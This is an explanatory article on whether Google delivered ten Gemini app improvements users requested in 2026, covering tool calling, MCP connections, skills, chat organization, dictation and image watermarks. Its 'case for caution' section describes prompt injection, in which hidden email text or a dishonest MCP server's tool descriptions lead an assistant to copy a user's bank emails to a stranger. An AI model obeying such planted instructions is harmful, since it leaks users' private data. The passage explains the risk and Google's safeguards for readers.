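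For some weeks in the autumn, tool calling may well have been worse for free users than it had been in the summer. They received 3.6 Flash in July but had only Flash-Lite after October 9. In November Google began using Hydrogen for free tasks in the six countries, and by early December it offered the model to everyone in the app.

The clearest published gain is in Gemini Live, the spoken mode. On December 2, Google announced that Gemini 4 Live had scored 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, a benchmark for voice agents, compared with 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live. Google cited the score as evidence that the new model completes complex tasks more reliably. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the failure rate fell from about 35% to 20%.

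That would be a noticeable gain by most standards, although one task in five would still fail. It came almost five months after Woodward's promise. It applies to speech, so it doesn't show how much Gemini improved at handling typed requests.

Google measured the 79.6% with the model at its high thinking level, which makes it reason for longer before it answers. Developers can choose that level for their own products, but Google's announcement doesn't specify which level the Gemini app uses, so people using the app may not get the same performance.

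On December 1, Google also published a test of how well its models extract data from documents. The models extracted data from 1,036 scientific papers, and Google compared the results with datasets that experts had compiled. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.65 and Neon 0.63 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses correct items or adds wrong ones.

Google reports that its earlier models often overlooked spreadsheets attached to the papers, and that the new ones read supplementary files more thoroughly. Gemini should do far better on a plumber's invoice, which is much simpler than a scientific paper, but overlooking an attachment would be just as damaging there. The scores also show that even Google's strongest model in the app could still miss or misread information in long documents.

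### Why a model's score doesn't settle how the app performs

In an experiment it published on November 25, Google showed that the same model can do very well or very badly depending on the tools it works with. It asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to identify 100 chemical compounds from mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments that molecules break into.

With no internet access or special tools, all three identified fewer than 4% of the compounds. With internet access, they could write their own programs to search chemical databases, but those programs often failed on noisy data. Argon and Carbon missed between a quarter and a third of the compounds, and the smaller 3.8 Flash missed more than three-quarters.

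Google then gave the models ready-made tools for searching the databases and checking the results. With these tools, all three succeeded in about 97% of attempts. The weakest model had failed most of the time without them, and Google had not changed the model itself.

Google ran this test itself, on chemistry, in Antigravity rather than the Gemini app, so it doesn't show how often Gemini succeeds with Gmail. It does suggest that Google can greatly reduce some tool-calling problems by improving the tools, without waiting for a new model. A better description of the email search tool, or a search that returns fewer irrelevant messages, might help free users as much as an upgrade would. Even an excellent model will fail if Gmail's search doesn't return the invoice.

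Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. Mohan described coding benchmarks as clean and unambiguous, usually with one isolated bug and a test already written to check the fix. Real projects have unstated requirements and parts that depend on each other. Similarly, a user may have three invoices from the same plumber, one of them corrected, and two spreadsheets called "Budget". A sensible assistant would ask which ones the user meant, but a benchmark that expects a single correct action may not reward that.

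An average score also hides the pattern of failures. A system that completes 80% of tasks might always fail at the same 20%, so users can learn what to avoid. Or it might fail at any task one time in five, so a request that worked on Monday could fail on Tuesday. The second pattern would make the system feel much less reliable.

A useful outside test of the app would check the finished work rather than Gemini's account of it. The tester could fill a mailbox with invoices whose totals are known, make the same requests in Chat and in Tasks on free and paid accounts, and compare the spreadsheets with the right answers. Counting wrong numbers, unfinished jobs and false claims of success separately would help, because a user can recover from an unfinished job much more easily than from an error they don't know about. There is no success rate from July for comparison, so the test would show only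 how well the app works now.

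## Connecting other companies' apps and adding custom skills

The fourth request was for a way to connect Gemini to services of the user's choice through the MCP standard, and to save instructions for repeated jobs. Such connections could help a baker whose orders are in another company's software, for example, where better links to Gmail and Sheets would not. Woodward promised to make Spark's early support for both features "more widely available". According to 9to5Google's copy of the answer, Google was also "adding more MCPs", which presumably meant more connections that use the standard.

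### How MCP works

A service that supports MCP runs a server, a program that offers the service's functions to AI assistants in a standard form. The assistant's app contains a matching part called a client. According to Google Cloud's *Configure MCP in an AI application*, the client needs at least the server's web address. Suppose the baker's ordering software has an MCP server, and the baker wants to know how much flour the shop bought in September.

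1. The baker gives the Gemini app the server's address, signs in to the ordering software and approves the connection.
2. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns it. One might be "search_orders", with the description "Find past orders by product and date".
3. The app passes these descriptions to the model along with the baker's question. The model chooses "search_orders" and fills in "flour" and the dates.
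4. The client sends that request to the server, which searches the orders.
5. The server returns the matching orders, and the model adds up the flour and answers.

A standard saves developers from building a separate link for each pair of assistant and service. Connecting five assistants to 40 services would otherwise take 200 links. With MCP, each assistant needs one client program and each service needs one server, or 45 programs in total.

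However, Google Cloud warns that too many tools can overload an agent, and it lets developers give the agent a smaller set. If a Gemini user connects 30 apps, the model has many more tool descriptions to choose between, so allowing many connections to meet the fourth request could make tool calling, the subject of the second, less reliable.

### Partner apps, custom connections and skills

A partner app is one that Google has accepted into Gemini's directory. The user finds it in a menu, connects it and signs in. Search Engine Journal reports that Google built the first partner apps (OpenTable, Canva and Instacart) on MCP, so a partner app can work the same way as the baker's connection.

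Users set up a custom connection by supplying the server's address, according to the Gemini instructions from MarginEdge, a restaurant-software company. This lets them use a service that Google doesn't know about, but they have to decide whether to trust whoever runs the server.

A custom skill doesn't connect Gemini to anything. It is a piece of saved text, and a short one might read:

> When I paste notes from a meeting, list the decisions first. Then list each job, who is doing it and the deadline. If the notes give no deadline, write "no date set".

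A skill can also specify which tools to use. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives the example of combining a travel-booking skill with a Gmail-writing skill to rebook a room and send a confirmation. The skills contain instructions for the job, but Gemini still needs a connection to Gmail to send the message.

### Who had Spark, and when

In July, custom connections and custom skills were useful only to people with Spark, the agent now called Tasks. Google's log of Spark updates and its release notes give these dates for the agent.

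| Rollout began | Plan | Where |
|---|---|---|
| After May 19, 2026 | Ultra | United States |
| June 17 | Ultra | Most other places with the Gemini app |
| July 14 | Ultra | Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan and South Korea, but still not the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area |
| July 16 | Pro | United States, in English |
| November 17 | Free | United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |

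Some partner apps were already available outside Spark in July. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* lists five partners for the agent, and three of them (Canva, Instacart and OpenTable) had begun rolling out to ordinary Gemini chats in May, according to Google's release notes.

### Skills reach the main chat

Google first made skills easier to create. According to its log, from July 17 users could type "interview me" to have Spark help them set up their first skills and tasks. This helped people who didn't know what to write, but only if they already had Spark.

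The larger change came on September 30, when Google began rolling out skills in the main Gemini chat to users aged 18 and over worldwide, including in countries without Spark. According to Google's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Gemini can build a skill from an existing chat, apply it automatically when a prompt matches, and use several skills together.

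Gemini already had a similar feature called Gems, which are customized versions of the assistant with their own saved instructions. Google plans to convert Gems into skills when it retires them. Users don't have to open a skill first, as they do with a Gem. Automatic matching can pick the wrong skill, for example by applying the meeting-notes format to something that isn't a meeting, but the user can edit the skill or turn it off.

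On October 13 Google announced a Customize menu for skills and connected apps, available on every plan. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills*, found it working on the web on October 21, with tabs for suggestions, connections and skills. The skills tab had ready-made examples, such as preparing for a meeting, and a button for creating new skills. For adults, this meets the part of the request about custom skills.

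### More partner apps, mostly in the United States

The directory grew quickly after July. On August 12 Google named 13 more partners, according to PPC Land's *Google adds Granola to Gemini 12 days after it was sued* (2026). *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps* (McNeal, 2026) reported another group on September 23, including Airtable, Adobe, Peloton and SeatGeek. Google had planned some of this before Woodward asked for complaints, since it had named Zillow, Adobe and Box as future partners in May.

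It's hard to say exactly how much the directory grew, because the published totals count different things:

- PPC Land found 41 apps in Google's help documentation in August.
- Google's October 13 release note gives "more than 40".
- Digital Matters' *Gemini Connected Apps and the New Customize Menu* (2026) counted 83 entries in Google's table on October 19, including phone makers' apps such as Samsung Notes.
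- Google's figure on October 28 was more than 50, across both Gemini and Google Search.

Comparing Spark's five partners in July with the 50 in October would therefore exaggerate the growth. The app also had some outside connections before July, including Spotify, WhatsApp and GitHub. The named new connections are better evidence, and they show that Google kept its promise to add more.

Access to other companies' apps depends more on where a user lives than on their plan. According to the October release note, most connected apps work only in English in the United States, and some are available in other English-speaking regions, Brazil and India. So a free user in Chicago could have more partner apps than an Ultra subscriber in Berlin.

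In the summer, it was unclear how outside developers could get into the directory. In August, a software vendor asked on Google's developer forum whether Google had a public program or worked by invitation (*How can third-party software vendors integrate with Gemini Spark*). On October 28, Google announced a public program, the Connected Apps Platform, where developers can build and track apps for Gemini and Search (Mistry and Lowe, 2026, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place*).

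The platform began as a limited preview. Rao (2026), in *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*, reported that developers had to be in the United States and join a waitlist, and that Google would admit them in phases. The platform could eventually let small companies join the directory without waiting for Google to approach them.

Google's policy for the platform bars misleading descriptions meant to get an app picked, according to *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini* (Southern, 2026). The model relies on apps' descriptions to choose a tool, so a restaurant-booking app that described itself as the right tool for every question about food could attract requests that should go to a recipe service.

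### Who can add a custom MCP server

Custom connections became available much less widely than skills did. According to MarginEdge's instructions from early August, users need AI Pro or Ultra to add custom apps, and can't add them on AI Plus or the free plan.

ZoomInfo, a sales-data company, listed further conditions that month. Users had to be adults in the United States with a personal Google account, work in English, and add the connection from the web version of Gemini. They also had to leave on Keep Activity, the setting that lets Google save their Gemini history. Plushcap's *Gemini Web MCP Setup* adds that a custom connection worked only in Spark tasks, not in general chat.

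A user in the Superhuman forum thread *Superhuman Docs MCP with Gemini Spark* reported seeing the option to add custom connections after Google extended Spark to Pro accounts in other English-speaking countries, which suggests a wider release. The user could sign in to Superhuman's document service, but the connection then failed. They suspected that Superhuman didn't yet trust Google's sign-in address, in which case Google's part may have been working. One failed attempt isn't much evidence that custom connections were usable outside the United States.

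Google made Tasks free in six countries on November 17. Its release notes for that day cover purchases, phone calls, and sending jobs to Gemini by text or email, but they don't mention custom connections, so free users may not have gained those. Digital Matters wrote in late October that custom connections were still for personal accounts only.

An ordinary AI Pro subscriber in the United States can very probably add a custom MCP server. By early December, Google had not clearly confirmed that free users, or subscribers in most other countries, could do the same. Google kept its literal promise within a week of the list, but users got only part of what they asked for. Skills reached adults on every plan, partner apps reached mainly Americans, and custom connections had the narrowest release.

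Gemini also seems to have been stricter than its competitors. ZoomInfo, whose guides cover other assistants, wrote in August that Google restricts custom apps "more tightly than most clients". Google Cloud's documentation names Claude among the applications that can connect to an MCP server. Neither source gives enough detail to compare the plans and countries in which ChatGPT and Claude offered custom connections in December.

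### The case for caution

It makes sense to release custom connections slowly because each one gives the model more private information to read, or another place to send it. Google warns that an agent may come across prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a website, email or document to mislead an AI system.

For example, a user might connect Gmail and an outside note-taking service. A stranger could then send an email that uses invisible text to instruct the assistant to copy the user's recent bank emails into a note the stranger can read. The model receives both the user's request and the stranger's instructions as text, and may follow the stranger's instructions. The stranger doesn't need the user's password, because the user has already given the assistant access to both services.

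A dishonest operator of an MCP server could do something similar without an email, by hiding instructions in the tool descriptions or results the server sends to the model. Partner status reduces this danger, but it doesn't guarantee that a company treats personal data properly. Granola, an AI notetaker that Google named as a partner in August, was already facing a proposed class action accusing it of recording meetings without telling most participants.

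The day after Google announced Spark, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that people would soon put "very sensitive data" through it, and hoped that Google had made it "bullet-proof". Willison thought Spark was otherwise a leading candidate to cause the first great disaster in agent security, comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but did not report a flaw in it.

Google's help page for Spark describes several safeguards:

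- Gemini is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending messages, changing the user's data, buying things or submitting web forms.
- It may hand control of the browser to the user for passwords and payment details.
- It shows its plan, its progress, and the skills, apps and files it uses.
- It restricts its browsing to websites and actions relevant to the task.

Google says these measures don't guarantee protection, and calls the user's active supervision the most important defense. Confirmation works best for actions that are easy to recognize, such as sending an email. Searches on an outside server are harder to control because the search terms can contain private information, and Google doesn't include such searches in its examples of actions that need confirmation.

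Companies get stronger protection than people with personal accounts, who have no administrator to check a connection. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses, an organization must override a policy that blocks custom connections and allow the server's domain names before it can add one, according to Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store*.

An agent is also hardest to supervise when it is most useful. Google advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive information, and warns that users who are offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended. Yet in November it suggested using Tasks for a daily morning briefing drawn from the user's email and calendar. To prepare that briefing, the agent reads messages from strangers every day, often before the user is awake.

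## Organizing chats, editing messages, Deep Research, dictation and scrolling

Five of the ten requests concerned the chat window and the list of old conversations beside it. None would depend on another company or give an agent new powers, so Google had less reason to be cautious about them than about custom connections.

### Folders for chats

In July, Gemini users could search their old chats by keyword, pin the important ones, or sort them into notebooks. Google launched notebooks for subscribers on the web on April 8, 2026, and extended them to free users by April 17 and to phones on April 30. Google's *Try notebooks in Gemini to easily keep track of projects* describes them as "personal knowledge bases shared across Google products".

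A notebook can hold chats, documents, PDFs and custom instructions for Gemini, according to Android Authority. To file a chat, the user opens the menu beside it, chooses "Add to notebook" and picks a notebook. 9to5Google (2026) wrote in April that people could use notebooks "like simple folders", yet folders came third among the complaints ten weeks later.

Woodward admitted that notebooks were "not enough" but didn't explain what they lacked. 9to5Google said that Google had clearly wanted to tie them to NotebookLM, and that people also wanted "a more basic folder organization". That seems right, because putting a chat in a notebook does more than file it.

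Adding a chat to a notebook can change Gemini's answers. According to 9to5Google's *Notebooks are now available for free Gemini app users* (2026), Gemini uses every chat in a notebook when it responds there. For example, if one chat in a recipe notebook is about a dinner for a guest with a nut allergy, Gemini may leave out the almonds when the user asks there for a birthday cake a month later. This helps when all the chats serve one project, but someone who only wanted to organize their chats may not expect it. Users who know about the setting can turn this "notebook memory" off.

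Filed chats also sync automatically with NotebookLM, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*, a help page that still uses this old name for the tool. But notebooks that a user had shared, or that someone had shared with them, did not appear in the Gemini app, so users had to open NotebookLM to find them.

Each notebook is also limited to 50 sources for free users, 100 for AI Plus subscribers, 300 for Pro subscribers and 600 for Ultra subscribers. Android Authority (2026) reported that chats can serve as sources, but it isn't clear whether every filed chat counts towards the limit. If it does, a free user's recipe notebook would be full after 50 chats.

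Filing old chats also takes work. *Gemini could soon make it easier to purge old, unwanted conversations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) described the phone app's menu in late October as notebooks first, with a list of all past chats underneath. If the list does include every chat, moving one into a notebook doesn't shorten it. Users could pin, share or delete only one chat at a time. If they also have to file chats one at a time, someone with 300 old chats would need 50 minutes at ten seconds per chat.

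These are the relevant changes between Woodward's promise of a rethink and late November, including some that exist only in the app's code:

| Date in 2026 | Feature | What it does | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 21 | Collections | Groups notebooks together in Gemini Notebook | Yes |
| September 18 | Notebooks for work and school accounts | Same as for personal accounts | Yes, if the organization's administrator turns on Gemini features |
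| September 26 | Projects | Not yet clear | No, found in code |
| September 28 | New side panel | Filters chats by status | Yes, on Android and iPhone |
| October 26 | Selecting several chats | Deletes them together | No, found in code |
| November 23 | Archiving | Hides a chat without deleting it | No, found in code |
| November 23 | Spaces | Not yet clear | No, found in code |

Collections sounds the most like folders. Android Authority compared a collection to a playlist of related notebooks, but Vargas (2026), in *Gemini Notebook's new Collections arrive*, called the feature "more limited than a proper folder system". Google released it within two weeks of Woodward's list, so it was probably already in development. Collections also doesn't meet this request because it groups notebooks rather than individual chats. A user with thirty loose chats about moving house gains nothing from it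 until those chats are in notebooks.

The September 18 release gave more people access to notebooks (Mehta, 2026, *Notebooks in Gemini arrive for Google Workspace and Education accounts*) but did not make the notebooks simpler.

Ten days later Google began rolling out the new side panel. It moved the search button to the top right and added filters for chats that are ready, need attention or are still in progress (Li, 2026, *Gemini app starts rolling out big side panel simplification, settings redesign*). Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini is working on a ton of useful UI changes*, had found these changes in the app's code five weeks earlier. They thought Google probably meant the last two filters for Spark tasks, and that the new search button would be harder to reach with one hand.

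The filters sort chats by status rather than subject, so they are useful for checking which of several jobs Gemini has finished, but not for finding last spring's chats about a mortgage.

### Projects, the unreleased feature

Projects looks more promising. On September 26, 石井 (2026), in *Gemini「プロジェクト」19種類のメニューとアイコン【アプリ解析】*, reported that a teardown of the Google app for Android, which contains Gemini's code, found 19 icons for Projects, with labels including travel, finance, pets, research and folder. 石井 expected users to pick an icon to match a goal, such as passing an exam or losing weight, and then chat with a Gemini specialized for that goal.

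The labels are weaker evidence than that. They include "Project icon" and "Change project icon", so the 19 items may only be pictures for decorating a project, and Projects could be an ordinary container for chats. An earlier teardown on the same blog, from September 7, described Projects as a way to help users reach goals, which gives 石井's reading some support. The folder icon doesn't settle the question, because an app can offer a folder picture for almost anything.

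The name is also confusing, because Google used "Projects" internally for the feature it released as notebooks. In March, Android Authority's *Gemini "Projects" may get a new name and a powerful NotebookLM tie-in* (2026) reported signs of the name change in the app's code. An article about Gemini Projects from last winter is probably about notebooks.

There is no sign that Google had launched the new Projects by early December. *新機能11個！2026年10月版「Gemini Drops」* (石井, 2026) lists the 11 features in Google's October highlights, and Projects isn't among them. Schenck and AssembleDebug also didn't mention it when they described the phone menu that month.

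In November, Oberoi and AssembleDebug reported in *Gemini could soon let you archive old chats instead of deleting them* (2026) that they had found Spaces in the code for the same menu. When they tapped "New Space", the app switched to its Task tab and filled in "Help me create a space", but Gemini could not interpret the request when they sent it. They speculated that Spaces might become a workspace where several people and the AI edit the same documents, as in a ChatGPT feature of the same name. Spaces could also be a new name for Projects, since Google has renamed such a feature before, but nothing they found connects the two.

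They considered the archive option much closer to release because it already looked polished. Users would press and hold a chat, tap "Archive", and later find it through a filter in the side panel. ChatGPT users have to open the settings to see their archived chats. Archiving would shorten the chat list, which seems to stay long even with notebooks, though the archived chats would still be ungrouped.

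Google had not met the third request, because users still lacked a feature just for grouping chats. The test was whether a user can put any chat in a named folder or project and find it there. Notebooks arguably pass, but they would also have passed in July, when Woodward called them "not enough", so they can't count as the fix. The code suggests that Google is working on something in this area.

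### Deep Research: exporting reports and changing models

In July, people who used Deep Research couldn't export a finished report to NotebookLM or switch to an ordinary model in the same chat.

Both problems arise after the report is finished. Someone with a long report on heat pumps may want to keep it with their other documents about the house. They may also want to ask a small question that an ordinary model could answer from the report, such as which of the recommended pumps is quietest. Another round of research would take longer and could use up part of their quota, since each plan limits how many reports a user can create, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*.

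"I wasn't aware of these pain points," Woodward replied. Android Authority called this candid and "probably the purpose of the exercise". The reply also suggests that Google was at an earlier stage with these complaints than with Workspace, where everyone already agreed there was a problem.

Users had some indirect ways to move a report. According to the Tom's Guide article *Google Gemini's Deep Research can now scan your emails, spreadsheets and chats*, they could export it as a Google Doc or turn it into an AI-generated podcast. They could then add the document to a notebook, and from April they could also add the whole chat. People still asked for an export option in July, so these methods either worked badly or were hard to find.

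Google made this easier in October by turning Gemini Notebook into a connected app, as Li (2026) reported on October 23 in *Gemini Notebook now available as Connected App for deeper integration*. McNeal (2026) explains in *You can now manage Gemini Notebooks directly from your Gemini chats* that users can type "@Gemini Notebook" in a chat to create a notebook, add sources to it, save notes or ask about its contents. Google offers this to personal accounts and Workspace customers.

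In principle, a user can finish the heat pump report and ask Gemini in the same chat to save it to the house notebook, which would be very close to what people requested. But McNeal's list of what the connection can do doesn't mention Deep Research reports. A long report is also harder to save intact than a short note, because if the model has to write out the text again to pass it on, it may shorten the report or lose some of the source links. The user can check by comparing the saved copy with the original.

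Google has therefore probably met part of the export half of the request. A direct button that sends the complete report, with its links, would fully meet that half.

It isn't clear whether users can now also switch from Deep Research to a current model, such as Gemini 4 Argon, and back without opening a new chat. The notebook connection doesn't affect this, because it moves material between products without changing the chat's mode. Google's October highlights don't include a change to Deep Research, but they cover only that month's main features. Until someone confirms that users can switch, the request is at best partly done.

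### Editing any message

In July, users could apparently edit their latest prompt but not earlier ones. Woodward answered "On it" and promised to keep chat branching as well.

Branching leaves the original chat unchanged, but editing changes a message in place, so Google has to decide what happens to the messages after it. If a user corrects the second prompt in a chat of ten exchanges, the app could delete the eight later exchanges, keep them as an older version of the chat, or leave them where they are. With the last option, Gemini would have a history in which some answers are based on the corrected prompt and others on the mistake.

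This matters more in Gemini than in ChatGPT or Claude because, as the Artificial Ideas guide found in May, Gemini didn't keep the old version after an edit. As long as users can edit only the latest prompt, they lose at most one exchange. If Google let them edit any message without saving the old version, someone who fixed a typo near the top could lose most of a long conversation.

If Google kept both features, careful users could work around this by branching from the last response, which copies the whole chat, and then editing the early message in the copy. This is clumsy, but it would preserve the original chat.

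It isn't clear whether Google has extended editing to older messages. The change isn't in the October highlights, but an improvement to an existing button could easily be too small to list there. A user can check by trying to edit the second prompt in a long chat they don't mind losing.

The file editor that Google released on October 29 doesn't solve this. *Google brings richer document editing to Gemini on mobile and the web* (Schenck, 2026) describes how it lets users work directly with a document's preview to explain what should change. But a wrong month in an early prompt stays there, and Gemini may repeat it in its next answer.

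### Voice dictation

Users complained that dictation in the Gemini app made too many mistakes. Dictation, unlike the spoken mode Gemini Live, puts the user's words in the prompt box as text, where the user can read them before sending. Errors are easy to miss on a phone, though, and if a user planning a party says "fifteen" guests and the app writes "fifty", Gemini will plan for the wrong number.

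The complaint could affect many people. In August, Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reported that 63% of users talk directly to Gemini. That figure covers all voice use, so the share who dictate prompts may be much smaller.

On July 29, twenty days after Woodward promised to make dictation a priority, Google released a dictation feature for the Mac. The user holds down the Fn key and speaks, and Gemini puts "clean, polished text" at the cursor in whichever program is open. According to Google, it tidies up hesitations and self-corrections. With another setting turned on, the user can highlight a paragraph and tell Gemini to rewrite it. The feature was free for everyone with the Mac app but was available only in English.

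The new Mac feature adds a way to use speech on a computer, but the complaint was about dictation accuracy in the Gemini app. Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) says the feature works in "any active window", so a Mac user could presumably also use it to dictate a prompt to Gemini. It doesn't help people who dictate on a phone, and Google's release note doesn't give an error rate for the Mac.

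Polished text also makes accuracy harder to judge. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a user says "Tuesday, no, sorry, Wednesday" and the app writes "Wednesday", three of the four spoken words are missing and the error rate is 75%, even though the user got the text they wanted. A smooth, well-punctuated sentence with a wrong number in it has a low error rate but may cause more trouble than a messy one with the right number.

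A fair test would therefore run the same recordings through July's app and today's, and count the mistakes that change the meaning. Without July transcripts, users can only compare today's app with their memory of July's. The Mac release doesn't meet that test. It isn't clear whether dictation on phones has improved, and Google could have added a better speech model to the app without announcing it.

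### Scrolling on phones

The complaint about scrolling got the shortest answer on the list, "Doing this". Woodward didn't describe the bugs, so it's hard to know which ones Google meant to fix or whether Android and iPhone users had the same ones.

Google could have fixed the scrolling problems in an app update without announcing it. Oberoi and AssembleDebug examined version 17.52 of the Google app for Android in late August and version 17.78 in late November. If Google released every version in between, it updated the app about twice a week.

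The September side panel, which changed how users search and filter their old chats, is the most visible change to the phone app's navigation in this period. In describing these changes, Li did not mention scrolling through a conversation, and a redesign can introduce bugs as well as fix them.

So it isn't clear whether this promise, one of Woodward's firmest, has been kept. People who had the trouble in July and still use the same phone are best placed to check. They could open a long chat with pictures and tables, scroll up while Gemini is still writing, and see whether the page stays where they put it.

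## Visible watermarks and images of celebrities

The sixth and tenth requests were for Google to relax safeguards that protect people other than the user, such as those who come across a generated picture online or whose faces appear in it. Google granted the request about watermarks within about five weeks and refused the one about celebrities.

### Three ways to mark a picture

The mark users complained about is a small star, the Gemini logo, in the bottom right corner of a picture. Google also adds two invisible marks. SynthID is a watermark in the pixels. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the file, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which developed the standard. Companies often call these records Content Credentials.

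Suppose someone asks Gemini for a picture of a flooded high street and posts it in a group chat. A neighbor who recognizes the Gemini star watermark can tell at a glance that the flood isn't real. But the star doesn't include the words "AI-generated", so a neighbor who has never used Gemini won't know what it means, and anyone can crop it out.

Google's SynthID changes the picture in ways too faint to see, and a detector later looks for the pattern of those changes. The pattern is part of the image, so it can survive when someone copies the picture without the rest of the file.

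With C2PA, Google's software computes a digital fingerprint of the picture when Gemini saves it, then signs the fingerprint together with a record of how the picture was made. A checking program later computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. If someone has edited the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the fingerprints won't match, and Google Cloud treats any such edit as tampering. The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the record.

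| Mark | Who can read it | After cropping | After a screenshot | After compression or re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | Anyone who recognizes it | Gone if the crop removes the corner | Stays | Stays |
| SynthID | Anyone with access to Google's detector, for example in Gemini | Should survive a small crop | Usually still readable | Usually survives, according to Google |
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with a program that supports it, such as Google Photos | Invalid or lost, unless the editing program supports the standard | Lost | Invalid or lost, unless the program supports the standard |

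Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says a picture's SynthID watermark usually survives rescaling, recoloring or compression, but may not survive many alterations. It gives no survival rate. For screenshots, it advises cropping tightly around the picture and not uploading a collage.

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, but the same page overstates what a negative result shows. It says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. That can't be right if heavy editing sometimes destroys the watermark or some edits are too small to carry one, as the page also says.

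In July 2026, fact-checkers found that even a positive result could be wrong. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) described how the fact-checking site Lead Stories tested Gemini with a real photo, a real video, and an AI-made version of each. In each of four chats, the testers uploaded a file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file. It therefore identified a real photo uploaded after a fake one as AI-made, and reported no watermark in a fake uploaded after a real one.

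Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results somewhere between calling the detector and answering the user, so the watermark itself was probably not at fault. That would be a tool-calling failure, the subject of the second request. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's retests supported this. The experiment didn't measure the detector's own error rate.

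Checking also takes some effort. Users must sign in, can check only about ten images a day, and can upload only videos shorter than 90 seconds. Gemini recognizes only the SynthID watermarks that Google's own tools add. OpenAI uses SynthID too, but the neighbor would have to check a ChatGPT picture on OpenAI's website. Someone who doesn't know which company's tool made a picture may have to try several detectors, and could still miss a picture from a company that uses none of these marks.

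### From the July answer to the August setting

Google has changed its policy on visible marks several times. It relied on SynthID alone to mark its AI videos until June 2025, when Woodward announced a visible mark for Veo 3, Google's video model at the time. Business Today (2025) called the mark "very subtle and easy to miss". Google left it off videos made in Flow, its AI filmmaking tool, by subscribers to the Ultra plan, which then cost $249.99 a month.

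Google made a similar exception for pictures that November, when it released Nano Banana Pro. According to Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026), Ultra subscribers and developers using AI Studio got pictures without the logo, while free and Pro users still got it. This made the watermark harder to defend as a safety measure, because people with expensive subscriptions can also make misleading pictures.

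Some complaints were about more than the watermark's appearance. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lashari reported that the star was spoiling videos made from Gemini pictures. Flow treated the star as an object in the scene, so it stayed in the video and sometimes moved or warped from frame to frame. Cropping each picture first would have avoided this but changed the framing.

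On July 9, 2026, Woodward said only that Google would see what it could adjust under rules that differ between countries. On July 24, Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) reported that the code of the Google app for Android contained an unreleased menu item called "Watermark settings". The code didn't show whether the option would work on old pictures.

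Woodward announced the finished setting on August 14. It covers pictures from Nano Banana, videos from Omni and songs from Lyria, Google's music model. "Papercut fixed," he wrote (Thurrott, 2026). Developers call a small but persistent annoyance a papercut. SynthID and C2PA metadata stay in the file whichever option the user picks.

Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) linked the change to Woodward's July list. Google handled this request quickly compared with the others, but it had less to build because it could already produce pictures without the logo for Ultra subscribers.

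### Who can turn the mark off

The setting, called Media Watermark, is on by default. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, found the setting in both free and Pro accounts. It applies only to new work, so files already downloaded keep their logo, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*.

The web version got the setting first. On August 19, users could change it only there, but their choice also applied in the phone app, according to Roboin's *No external tools needed* (2026). Flow has its own switch in the menu under the user's profile picture. Woodward said Google Search would get the setting next but gave no date.

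Woodward excluded countries whose laws require a visible watermark, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* noted that Google had not published a list of them for the Gemini app. The best available guide is Google's help page for Flow, which says that users who live in India, South Korea or Vietnam get a visible watermark automatically. The Gemini setting probably follows the same rule.

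Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) adds, without naming its source, that Ultra subscribers in those three countries can use the setting and that work and school accounts don't have it. The first claim is doubtful because Google's Flow page mentions no exception for Ultra. The second is plausible and would matter to a designer whose employer pays for Gemini.

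Google has therefore met the test for the sixth request on personal accounts, though there is some doubt about which countries it excludes. Free users in most places can now save a picture without the logo, which is what people asked for. If work and school accounts don't have the setting, some professionals who wanted it still can't use it.

### Which laws require a mark people can see

AI rules do "vary by country," as Woodward said. Some laws require a label that people can see, while others require a mark that software can detect, and not all of them make the company behind the image generator responsible. The laws of the European Union, California and China show the main differences.

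| Law | Start date | What the AI company must do | Must people be able to see a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026, as first enacted | Mark AI-made media so that software can detect it | Not on every picture, but whoever publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026, after a delay | Add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool | Only if the user chooses it |
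| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Yes, with an exception |

EU law requires Google to make its pictures detectable as AI-generated, but the person or organization that uses the AI system to make a deepfake must tell viewers about it. For example, if an advertising agency in Madrid turns off the star watermark and publishes a realistic fake of a real person, the agency is responsible for telling viewers. The rules are lighter for obvious satire and art, and they don't cover purely personal use.

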